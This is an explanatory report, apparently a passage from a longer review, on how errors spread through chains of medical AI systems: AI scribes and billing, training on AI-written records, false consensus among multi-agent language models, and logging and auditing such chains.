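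Billing data clearly show an increase in visits billed at higher levels but do not establish its cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

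However, the analysis had no comparison group, the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, and scribes spread widely only towards the end of the period. Billing at higher levels was also rising in physicians' offices nationwide. Trilliant Health thinks the scribes probably corrected earlier under-billing, while some insurers suspect inflated claims. The data are consistent with either explanation, and with a trend that had little to do with AI.

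UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, compared physicians who used scribes with colleagues who did not. According to TechTarget, the study covered 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million visits. Scribe users saw 2.8% more patients, and insurers denied the same proportion of claims in both groups. UCSF reasonably takes the denial rate as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but it is little evidence that the diagnoses were true. An insurer that compares a claim with the note behind it will find that they agree if both contain the same false diagnosis.

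Insurers have tried to detect the problem by looking for diagnoses without matching treatment. Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of US insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding raised costs by $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). The association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* links about $22 million of maternity care spending to one secondary diagnosis that hospitals billed with little evidence of corresponding treatment.

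The American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points instead to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler care out of hospitals. Both organisations have money at stake. An untreated diagnosis could be a mild condition that doctors used to leave out, or it could be false. Insurers could learn more by comparing the codes with test results, or the notes with recordings of the visits. GAO warns that some scribes may not keep the recordings or transcripts, so the original evidence could be lost soon after the first handoff.

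In prior authorization, each side's software can feed the other's. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a workshop where hospitals, insurers and technology companies discussed software that writes requests for approval on one side and assesses them on the other. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the number of messages about one request. This is anecdotal evidence from a private meeting, but there is a plausible mechanism. If an insurer's program returns only a denial, the hospital's program doesn't receive the reason it needs to choose what to send next. Participants wanted insurers to give a clear rationale and a structured next step.

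### Models trained on AI-written records

AI-written notes can also become training data for later models, and many such notes already exist. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. If a scribe tends to leave out a certain kind of finding, a model trained on its notes may underestimate how common that finding is.

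Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a rare finding, and each generation of a reporting model leaves out a fifth of the cases in the reports it learned from. After four generations, the reports would include only 41 of the 100 cases (100 × 0.8⁴). If reviewers restored half of the omissions in each generation, the reports would include 66.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested a much harsher version of this process. They trained a language model on real radiology reports and had it generate new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the generated reports alone, and repeated this until they had four such generations. The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the end, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample.

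Access to real images did not prevent the decline. In another experiment, each generation trained on the same 9,781 real chest X-rays, paired with the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, where a report mentions no acute findings although the X-ray shows something critical, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The exact figures deserve caution because they can't all be right. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images reported as showing pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, in a generation that supposedly classed 95.2% of images as normal. The models also performed poorly from the start. Physicians had to change 56.8% of the content in discharge summaries from a model trained only on real ones, compared with 87.6% in the last two generations.

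The experiment is best read as a worst case, because a hospital's training data would include older notes that people wrote, and many clinicians correct AI drafts before signing them. In the study by He and colleagues, mixing real reports into the training data slowed the decline, and a larger share of real reports slowed it more. Generating more synthetic reports did not prevent the decline. Filtering the synthetic reports for quality helped somewhat, but with only 25% real data the vocabulary still shrank to 93 words, compared with 43 without the filter.

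To control the mix of AI-written and clinician-written notes in training data, a developer has to know which notes AI wrote. The AI label would help, but it also covers notes that a clinician checked and largely rewrote. Excluding all labelled notes could remove most of the recent records, including those that describe new diseases and treatments. A developer who could also see the clinician's edits might keep the corrected notes and leave out the ones that nobody changed or checked.

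### What a receiving system could do

A program that receives an output with enough information about its origin can accept it, refuse it, give it less weight, go back to the original data or ask a person. For example, the ordering agent's choice might depend on the information that comes with the line "history of pulmonary embolism".

| Information with the line | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
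| A link to a flag meant only for deciding which scan to read first | Refuse to treat it as a diagnosis |
| The score of 0.62, and the fact that the scan was routine | Recalculate the probability, which is about 8% at a prevalence of 0.6% |
| A link to the original scan report | Open it and look for a later scan that settled the question |
| An AI label and nothing else | Search for the source, then ask the physician if there is none |

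Refusing to use an output is the simplest response, and it suits outputs used outside their purpose or for kinds of patients the model was never tested on. But like filtering out everything labeled as AI-generated, it loses true findings along with false ones. Refusing to base an order on a finding is safer than deleting it, because the physician can still see the finding and follow it up.

A program can sensibly give an output less weight when it has a probability and knows which patients that probability applies to. Without those details, it discounts good and bad outputs alike. Some insurers already treat visit notes in a similar way. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Doctors may lose money under such a rule if their notes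 are accurate but brief, while a scribe that writes long notes may meet its conditions.

A program's best option is usually to go back to the original data, because it can open a linked report very quickly. Singh and Pawar's results also suggest doing this early, while the claim is still a single figure or finding that a program can match with its source. But the source has to exist, and the program needs permission to read it. For a suspected clot, a program can find the radiologist's conclusion but would need another detector or a person to judge the scan.

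Asking a person makes sense when the sources leave the question open and the answer could change the decision. The physician needs the scan, the score and the reason for the question, because the summary line alone gives her no more information than the agent had. The agent should ask only about unconfirmed findings that a drug order depends on. At the workshop on prior authorization, one health care provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions", so the queue of requests to review kept growing. An agent that asked about every labelled entry would add to such a queue.

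The same options apply to AI-generated summaries that patients bring from health chatbots, which often come with no record of their origin. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that clinics find out which product wrote the summary, what data it used, how old the data were and how uncertain the conclusions are. Staff would then sort the summaries by risk and pass the serious ones to a clinician. Nobody has yet validated the proposal in practice, and the paper lists the extra documentation work among the things to measure.

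## Agreement among AI agents as evidence

Some developers try to catch a model's errors by having several AI agents discuss the same case. The user usually sees one answer and may learn that the agents agreed on it. How much that agreement should raise the user's confidence depends on what information each agent had before it agreed.

### How a multi-agent system reaches an answer

A *multi-agent system* consists of several language-model agents that exchange messages to reach one answer. Medical versions imitate a hospital meeting where specialists discuss a difficult patient. MedAgents, for example, works as follows:

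1. One agent reads the case and chooses specialties, such as radiology and surgery.
2. An agent for each specialty writes an analysis.
3. A coordinating agent combines the analyses into a report.
4. The specialists review the report, and the process repeats until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.
5. A decision agent gives the final answer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares MedAgents with five other systems. In Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), agents acting as general doctors talk until a supervisor agent finds that they agree. ReConcile has no coordinator and ends with a vote weighted by the agents' confidence. MDAgents gives simple questions to one agent and assembles specialist agents only for harder ones. ColaCare uses preset specialties. HealthcareAgent has separate agents check an analysis for ethical problems,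 emergencies and errors.

In these systems, an agent's specialty is only an instruction to the model. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, every agent in a discussion ran on the same model, so the "radiologist" and the "surgeon" had identical training.

### When a second flag adds evidence

At a prevalence of 10%, a flag from the clot detector in the running example raises the probability of a clot to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose a second detector with the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) flags the same scan. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36 to 1, and the probability rises to 97%. If the second detector only repeats the first one's flag, the probability stays at 67%, however many programs repeat it.

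Many real cases fall between these extremes, because two detectors may share some false alarms. The table shows the effect in 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a clot.

| Relation between the detectors | Scans with a clot that both flag | Scans without a clot that both flag | Probability of a clot when both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 | 2.25 | 97% |
| Half of their false alarms in common | 81 | 22.5 | 78% |
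| One repeats the other | 90 | 45 | 67% |

In every row, a clinician sees two flags from products with the same sensitivity and specificity. She can't tell the rows apart without knowing what input each system received and how often the systems fail together. Even detectors from different companies may mistake the same blur on a chest scan for a clot. An ultrasound of the patient's legs would be more independent evidence, because the blur can't affect it.

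In the running example, if five agents all recommended an anticoagulant after reading "history of pulmonary embolism", their agreement would add no evidence of a clot, because that line came from one flag.

People can also repeat a system's error. Palacios and colleagues showed two specialists the evidence and reasoning behind their system's predictions for young people with diabetes, but not the full patient records. Of 31 cases where the system was wrong, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion in 29, and both did in 24. A hospital that recorded these reviews as second opinions would greatly overstate their value.

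### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement is especially weak evidence when it comes from one model answering the same question repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested a system that draws eight answers at a time from a small model. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, all eight answers agreed immediately in 746 cases, and in 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. If each answer were independently wrong 30% of the time, all eight would be wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

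Wang and colleagues then searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. If the rates were 20% and 4%, then among 1,000 unanimous answers, 134 of them wrong, 27 wrong answers and 35 correct ones would change. A change is therefore a good reason to ask a clinician. But 11.4% of the unchanged answers would still be wrong, little better than the original 13.4%.

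Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. On exams, some shared "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question on which every model gave the same answer but the key listed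 a different one.

Agreement among better models is not necessarily stronger evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree with each other when they are wrong.

Unanimity still carries some information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models from different developers judged whether medical AI responses were appropriate. All four approved the same 31 responses; one clinician also approved 74% of these, and another approved 84%. Unanimity was the panel's most informative signal, but a hospital that skipped human review whenever all four models agreed would have let through several responses that a clinician considered overconfident.

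Models might also agree on an answer for different reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compared six models on 150 medical exam questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the clinical concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues conclude that agreement can hide different reasoning, but their figures don't establish this, because repeated runs of a single model on the same question shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the difference between models may therefore be ordinary variation in which concepts a model lists.

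### What happens during the discussion

Shared errors would matter less if agents corrected them in discussion. To find out whether they do, Zhu and colleagues built MedAgentAudit, a method for checking how a group of agents reaches its answer. They collected 3,600 logs from the six systems and had GPT-5.2 describe the failures in 720 of them. Two experts in medicine and AI sorted the failures into ten types, and expert review of 360 more logs found no new types.

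The main audit covered 14,400 cases. It used 600 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, half of them about images, and ran each question with four models in all six systems. A separate AI agent, the auditor, looked for the ten failures at fixed points without influencing the discussion. Medical experts later reviewed 20 of its flags for each type of failure.

| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags that experts confirmed |
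|---|---|---|
| An agent states a finding that the case doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| The chosen specialty doesn't fit the question | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| A conflict between agents stays unresolved | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
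| The majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |
| The decision follows an agent's authority | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| The decision ignores contradictory reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| The answer changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |

An unsupported observation can mislead the whole group. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later messages built on this description, and the agents eventually agreed on a wrong answer.

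The 98.42% is the share of cases in which an agent restated its view at least once without re-examining the evidence. It is not an error rate, since an agent that is already right may have nothing to add. But it does mean that later rounds rarely provide the independent check that would justify more confidence.

Zhu and colleagues use the term *authority bias* for decisions that rely on an agent's title or on a long, technical answer without checking the answer against the case. In a question about a pelvic CT scan, two specialist agents stayed with answer A, but the system chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. All the agents ran on the same model, so the label was no reason to prefer B.

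Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of first-round syntheses and 68.75% of third-round ones. Zhu and colleagues say the bias strengthens from round to round. However, several of the systems continue to another round only if the agents still disagree, so the third-round figure comes from more contentious cases. This could explain the rise even if discussion has no effect on the bias.

Suppression of a correct minority view was much less common, but it is the worst failure for a clinician because she sees only the wrong answer when the right one is in the log.

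### How reliable the audit is

To validate the auditor, three experts voted on each of 400 steps, with 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each type of failure. Measured against the experts' majority vote, the auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 0.845. Its specificity was 0.808.

That specificity doesn't apply to the full audit, because an auditor that wrongly flagged 19% of sound cases couldn't have reported suppressed minority views in only 5.11%. It is low because Zhu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the sample with flagged steps. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags (76%), which is a more useful figure. They confirmed 65% of the flags for authority bias, so if the auditor missed few cases, the true rate of authority bias may be nearer 19% than 29%. The experts also disagreed fairly often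 about authority bias and suppressed minority views, so the rates for both are approximate.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of clinical work. The agents couldn't examine the patient again or order a test to settle a disagreement, and the correct answer was always among the options. Real consultations could give them more chances both to make errors and to correct them.

Discussion did not improve accuracy overall. Across all of Zhu and colleagues' results, the multi-agent systems were right 73.3% of the time, and the same models working alone were right 73.7%. In 144 comparisons between a system and its own model working alone, the system did better in 57, worse in 70 and the same in 17. The systems did better in some settings, such as the hardest text questions, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 66% alone and between 69% and 73% in the six systems. Each comparison used only about 100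 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

### Where several agents did better than one

Teams of different models have produced better results than single models or teams of identical models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, used the MAC system with three doctor agents and a supervisor. On rare diseases, a team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the right diagnosis among its ten candidates in 61.4% of cases, compared with 56.4% for the best single model and 57.1% for the best team whose doctors all used the same model. Three Gemini doctors often did worse than Gemini alone.

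For the top diagnosis, the mixed team scored 39.3%, slightly higher than Gemini alone at 37.6%. On 165 complex published cases, the mixed team was right 60 times and a team of three o4-mini doctors 59 times.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, but o4-mini supervised every team in the main test and decided the final list. On the complex cases, Gemini alone was right 20.0% of the time, while a team of three Gemini agents supervised by o4-mini was right 33.9% of the time. Since o4-mini alone scored 32.1%, much of that improvement may have come from the supervisor.

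The mixed team also got some cases wrong that a comparison system got right, sometimes because two agents outvoted the one that was right. In three of the four datasets, these made up between 6.8% and 14.1% of all cases.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for keeping opinions independent. Four models from different developers answered separately, then ranked one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. One of the four, acting as chair, wrote the final answer. On 100 invented eye cases, a council of leading models was right 95.0% of the time, while its members averaged 90.8% individually. An AI judge found potential harm in 10.0% of the council's answers and 22.5% of its members' answers.

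A council's average member is an easy standard to beat. In a council of faster, cheaper models, GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often than the council did. A hospital that knew which model was safest would have done better to use that model alone, but it may not know this in advance for its own patients.

Misaghi and colleagues also report that omissions made up a larger share of harmful answers from councils (60.4%) than from single models (44.5%). They suggest that councils may drop relevant findings on which the agents don't agree. But because councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall, harmful omissions occurred in only about 9.7% of all their answers, compared with about 13.8% for single models.

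Agents can also help by dividing up the work. In *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025), specialist agents looked for warning signs of dangerous headaches. They beat a single model when given instructions based on clinical guidelines, but not reliably when given simple questions. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports that four agents with different tasks together raised diagnostic accuracy from 52.8% to 57.4%, although three of them lowered it when added alone. These gains come from doing parts of the task better, so they don't show how much to trust a unanimous answer.

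A different kind of program may provide a more independent second opinion than another language model, but that opinion also has to be accurate. Palacios and colleagues found that the errors of two conventional prediction models had correlations of 0.61 to 0.63 with each other and only 0.03 to 0.17 with the errors of their language-model system. Yet giving the system a conventional model's score clearly improved its predictions for only one of the outcomes they tested, which the conventional model already predicted well.

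### What the user should see

Suppose that five agents recommend an anticoagulant for the patient in the running example, and the physician sees "5 of 5 agree". The system could show her this instead:

| Information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Votes before discussion | Three for the drug, two for confirming the diagnosis first |
| Models | The same model for all five agents |
| Evidence consulted | All five read the chart summary, and none opened the scan report |
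| Reason for dissent | No second scan in the summary |
| Reason the dissenters changed their votes | They followed the "cardiologist" and cited no new evidence |
| Unresolved question | Whether anyone confirmed the embolism |

With this information, the physician can see that the five votes rest on one source. She also learns that the two dissenting votes were based on a good reason for caution, which was never addressed.

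The agents' votes before discussion are especially useful. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to follow initial disagreement and that the error rate rose when agreement took more rounds. Their system stops once all the agents agree, so its final vote is unanimous whether agreement came immediately or after several rounds. The system already logs the earlier votes, so showing them would need no further model calls.

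Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians see the distribution of votes, the dissenting reasons, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. They did not test whether seeing this information improves decisions. Many clinicians would not have time to read a full transcript, and most disagreements in it may not affect treatment. The display could therefore start with the disagreement most likely to change the decision and link to the evidence behind it.

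A downstream program can use more of the detail about each agent's model and inputs if it arrives in coded fields. For example, the program could count agents with the same model and the same inputs as one source when it estimates a probability.

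## Auditing a chain after the fact

Suppose the patient in the running example takes the proposed anticoagulant and has a serious bleed, and a radiologist who rereads the old scan finds no clot. The hospital will want to know how one flag led to a drug order. That requires *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a particular output or decision came about. The hospital may also want to know how often the same programs mislead its doctors, which requires an *audit*, a systematic check, from records and outcomes, of whether a system works as claimed. A good log may be enough to trace a single order, but judging whether such orders are usually right also requires finding out what was actually wrong with the patients.

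### A minimum record for one decision

Hospitals log who opens a patient's chart, but those logs don't record the use of AI models. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard log for this called MedLog. It creates one record each time a person or program uses a model. The record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. A shared run number can link all the calls in a chain.

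Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that when software acts on a model's output, a log of the order of steps doesn't explain why the software took that path. The log also needs the model version, the input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting path. Applied to the running example, these proposals suggest the following minimum record.

| Item | Possible entry | What it lets an investigator find out |
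|---|---|---|
| Run number and times | One number shared by all the steps | Which events belong together |
| Model and version | The exact version of each of the programs | Whether a known fault could be involved |
| Exact inputs | The CT images, and the notes as they stood when the summarising model read them | What each program could have known |
| Prompt and settings | The instructions to the drafting model | Whether the instructions told it to leave out doubtful wording |
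| Raw output and threshold | 0.62 and 0.50 | How close the decision was |
| What the screen showed | "History of pulmonary embolism", with no score or source | What the physician could have known |
| What the clinician did | Approved the order without opening the scan report | Whether anyone checked |
| Outcome | A bleed, and no clot on rereading the scan | Whether the decision was right |

The log needs separate entries for the raw output and the display because the two can differ, as they do in the dialysis service that Liu and colleagues describe. An investigator who had only one would misjudge either the model or the nurse who read the display. The service updates its estimates every 15 minutes, so the log should also record when the nurse looked.

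A clinician's response to an output shows how the clinician judged it, but is only weak evidence of whether the output was right. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that warns when tetanus is getting worse. For one patient, clinicians dismissed, doubted or otherwise did not confirm 25 alerts, five of which came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. An audit that treated every unconfirmed alert as a false alarm would have counted those five against the model.

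A log of model calls also can't include calls that never happened. MedLog creates a record even if the model crashes, but at the Dublin hospital described earlier, software never sent a fifth of the eligible scans to the clot detector. To notice the missing scans, an auditor has to compare the log with a separate list of scans the detector should have received.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

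Investigators may want to run the chain again to confirm that the log is right or to see what would have happened with a different input. The second run may not match the first.

Suppliers can update a model without changing its name. If the drafting model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital may have no copy of the version that wrote the report.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. Noori and colleagues in San Diego logged 3,766 calls to a model that answered questions about patients' charts for a sepsis care report, with repeated calls for the same question. Two answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. The model was very consistent about facts that the chart stated outright, such as pregnancy. But when it had to judge whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital, it contradicted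 itself at least once for 36.6% of patients. So a different answer on a single replay doesn't prove that the log is false. Investigators can run a step many times and report how often each answer appears. They should also give each step its logged input, because otherwise a chance difference early on can change every later step. Turning off the random choice helps, though Alnasir notes that results can also depend on the hardware.

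The patient's record will have changed too. If someone corrected the chart after the bleed, the summarising model will now read the corrected version. MedLog lets a hospital store a link to the clinical data instead of a copy. This is better for privacy, but the link is useful for a replay only if the record system keeps old versions.

Another problem in the running example is that the logs may be split among the maker of the detector, the maker of the record system and the supplier of the ordering agent, with different patient numbers and deletion dates. A hospital that didn't arrange for a shared run number beforehand would have to match the entries by time and patient, and could easily fail if one company had already deleted its log.

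### PROV-AGENT, a design for agent logs

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed design for chains that include agents. It extends PROV, a general provenance standard that FHIR's Provenance record also follows. PROV describes pieces of data, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT adds the agent itself, each tool it runs, and each model call, including its prompt, response and model settings. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software records these items while the agent works.

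Investigators can follow the resulting network of links in both directions. They could trace the proposed anticoagulant back through the agent's prompt to the summary, the report and the flag. They could also trace the flag forward to everything else that relied on it, such as a referral letter or an insurance code, and correct those too. Tracing forward is probably more useful for patients, because the false diagnosis may still be spreading when the hospital discovers it.

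Souza and colleagues demonstrated the design on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about each layer influences the next. They showed that the log could be used to answer five kinds of question, including where faulty data came from and what it affected. They did not measure whether people found errors faster or more often with the log. Their first version recorded little about the agent beyond its name and number.

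Medicine would add two difficulties. First, every step has to be logged in the same system, which is easier in one laboratory than in a hospital with several suppliers. Second, the design retrieves the model's response as the reasoning behind a decision, but a language model's stated reasons often don't match what influenced it. The log is still reliable evidence of what the model wrote, and methods such as MedAgentAudit, which looks for failures in agents' discussions, need this kind of log.

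### Which step caused the error

Once investigators can re-run the steps, they can test which one affected the final output. They replace one step's output with a corrected version, leave everything before it unchanged, and run the rest of the chain again. ClinHallu does much the same with the stages of a single model's reasoning. If an investigator ran each version of the example 20 times, the results might look like this.

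| Output that the investigator corrected | Runs that still proposed an anticoagulant |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| The detector's flag, removed | 0 of 20 |
| The draft report, changed to "suspected pulmonary embolism" | 4 of 20 |
| The summary, changed to "possible embolism on one scan, never confirmed" | 1 of 20 |

Correcting any of the three outputs would probably have prevented the order, so the test doesn't show which program was at fault. To determine that, the investigator also has to ask what each program was supposed to do with the input it received. The detector's maker disclosed that it raises some false alarms, and this was one of them. The summarising model never received the word "suspected", so the corrected summary contains information that the model could not have had. Only the drafting model failed at its own task, because it received the word and left it out.

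The test can also miss a cause. If two notes both gave the false diagnosis, correcting only one would change nothing because the agent would still read the other, so investigators would have to correct both together. Someone also has to write the corrected output. This is straightforward for a potassium level, but people may disagree about a judgement such as how strongly to word a doubtful finding.

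### Products that all pass in a chain that fails

Each product in a chain could have passed its own tests even though the chain as a whole was dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses the detector on 10,000 routine scans, as in the earlier example, and no radiologist checks the flags. The detector performs as its maker claims, flagging 54 of the 60 patients with a clot and 497 patients without one. The drafting and summarising models then pass on every flag as a diagnosis, and the agent proposes an anticoagulant each time.

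Each summary and order is correct when checked against its own input, but 497 of the 551 orders (90%) are for patients without a clot. An auditor who picked 50 of these orders at random and had a radiologist read the scans would expect to find about 45 mistakes, enough to stop the chain that day. A sample of orders can't include the six patients whose clots the detector missed, so the auditor also needs a sample of patients for whom the agent proposed nothing.

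This kind of audit takes little work when the true outcome is easy to find. In New York, Noori and colleagues checked 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment against the clinic's own records. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% would be missed, but 58.5% were. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so the problem would not have shown in the overall figures. Most clinical outcomes are much harder to establish, partly because the AI's own output affects them.

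### Treatment that makes a good warning look wrong

When a warning leads to treatment that works, the event it predicted doesn't happen, and a simple audit counts the warning as a false alarm. Suppose a service warns in 100 of 1,000 dialysis sessions that the patient's blood pressure will fall. Without action, it would have fallen in 60 of those 100 sessions. Nurses remove fluid more slowly and prevent 30 of these falls. In the other 900 sessions, blood pressure falls in 20 without a warning.

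| Measure | What an audit sees | Without the nurses' action |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were right | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Sensitivity | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

The service appears less accurate the better nurses respond to its alerts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of a tool that raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. The measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low, and the measured sensitivity about 40% too low. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

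Ansari and colleagues derive a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the event rate that the tool causes) ÷ (share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the service lowers the rate of events by 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and 0.10 of sessions have a warning. The corrected share is 0.30 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, which is correct. The 0.03 is hard to find. Their method estimates it from how well the treatment works and how much more often patients receive it since the hospital began using the tool. The estimate is reliable only if the hospital has data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who does badly, which nobody can verify. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, whereas the dialysis service makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

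A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the output for a few patients chosen at random and seeing what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may harm those patients once the tool has become part of normal care. That objection is strong for a tool with proven benefits, but much weaker for the many tools whose benefits are unproven, since hiding their output may do no harm. The comparison is easiest before launch, when a hospital can run the model silently for every patient without depriving anyone of care they had come to rely on. It can do the same with each new version.

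### Patients without a flag get fewer tests

Doctors look for a disease more often in patients whom a program has flagged, so an audit based on recorded diagnoses will overlook many of the cases the program missed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a clot and the program flags 90 of those 100. Doctors follow up every flagged patient and find all 90 clots. They follow up only a fifth of the other patients and find two of the ten missed clots. In the hospital's records, the program caught 90 of 92 clots, a sensitivity of 98% instead of 90%. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients would correct this, but most of them don't need the test. For scans, a second radiologist can review the existing images instead.

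Noori and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Bern, where a model warns intensive care staff of failing circulation. Patients had a blood test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, in the four hours after an alarm 74% of the time, and in similar periods without an alarm 60% of the time. The log can't show whether the alarms prompted the extra tests or doctors had noticed for themselves that patients were getting worse.

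In the same log, the model gave dangerously low risk scores to patients who had gone many hours without a lactate test. Among patients whose circulation was about to fail, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last test grew from under two hours to more than 22. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it scored patients without recent tests as lower risk. If a low score then makes doctors less likely to order a test, the next score will be lower still. The developers had checked for this effect before launch but found only a small one, because their evaluation data excluded the periods when measurements were missing.

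### The outcome an auditor chooses

Some diagnoses have several official definitions, and the choice of definition can change how well a model appears to perform. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a widely used sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under a definition common in research (5,832 cases), 0.85 under one for public health monitoring (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under one for reporting hospital quality (2,366 cases). A supplier quoting 0.94 and a critic quoting 0.85 could therefore both be correct.

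A warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor acts. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, the AUROC by the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the comparison, because another measure of the same predictions improved.

The research definition also depends on what doctors do. It requires signs of organ damage plus a suspected infection, which is defined as doctors having taken a culture and given antibiotics. A false alarm could lead a cautious doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The auditor would then record sepsis and count the false alarm as correct. This bias is opposite to the one from successful treatment, but an auditor can't assume that the two cancel out.

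### Models that spoil each other's data

Developers retrain models on data from recent patients, whose care the earlier model has influenced. If a model predicts that certain patients are likely to die, and doctors save many of them, the new data show patients with alarming test results who survived. A model trained on these data will underestimate the risk that those results indicate. The University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as "victims of their own success".

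Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The second model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
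| A hospital starts using both at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If the first model had started with a specificity of 80%, losing 39% of that would leave it at 49%, and about half of the patients who were going to survive would set off an alarm. The ranges are wide because the damage depends on the simulated conditions, so they are better evidence that the problem can be serious than of how large it would be in any real hospital.

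The two lower rows matter most for chains because they involve models that may come from different companies. The second model's developer could do everything properly and still get misleading data, without knowing the first model existed. Vaid's team recommends recording how and when predictions influence care, since most remedies depend on knowing this. With such a log, a developer could at least identify the patients whose treatment an alert had changed.

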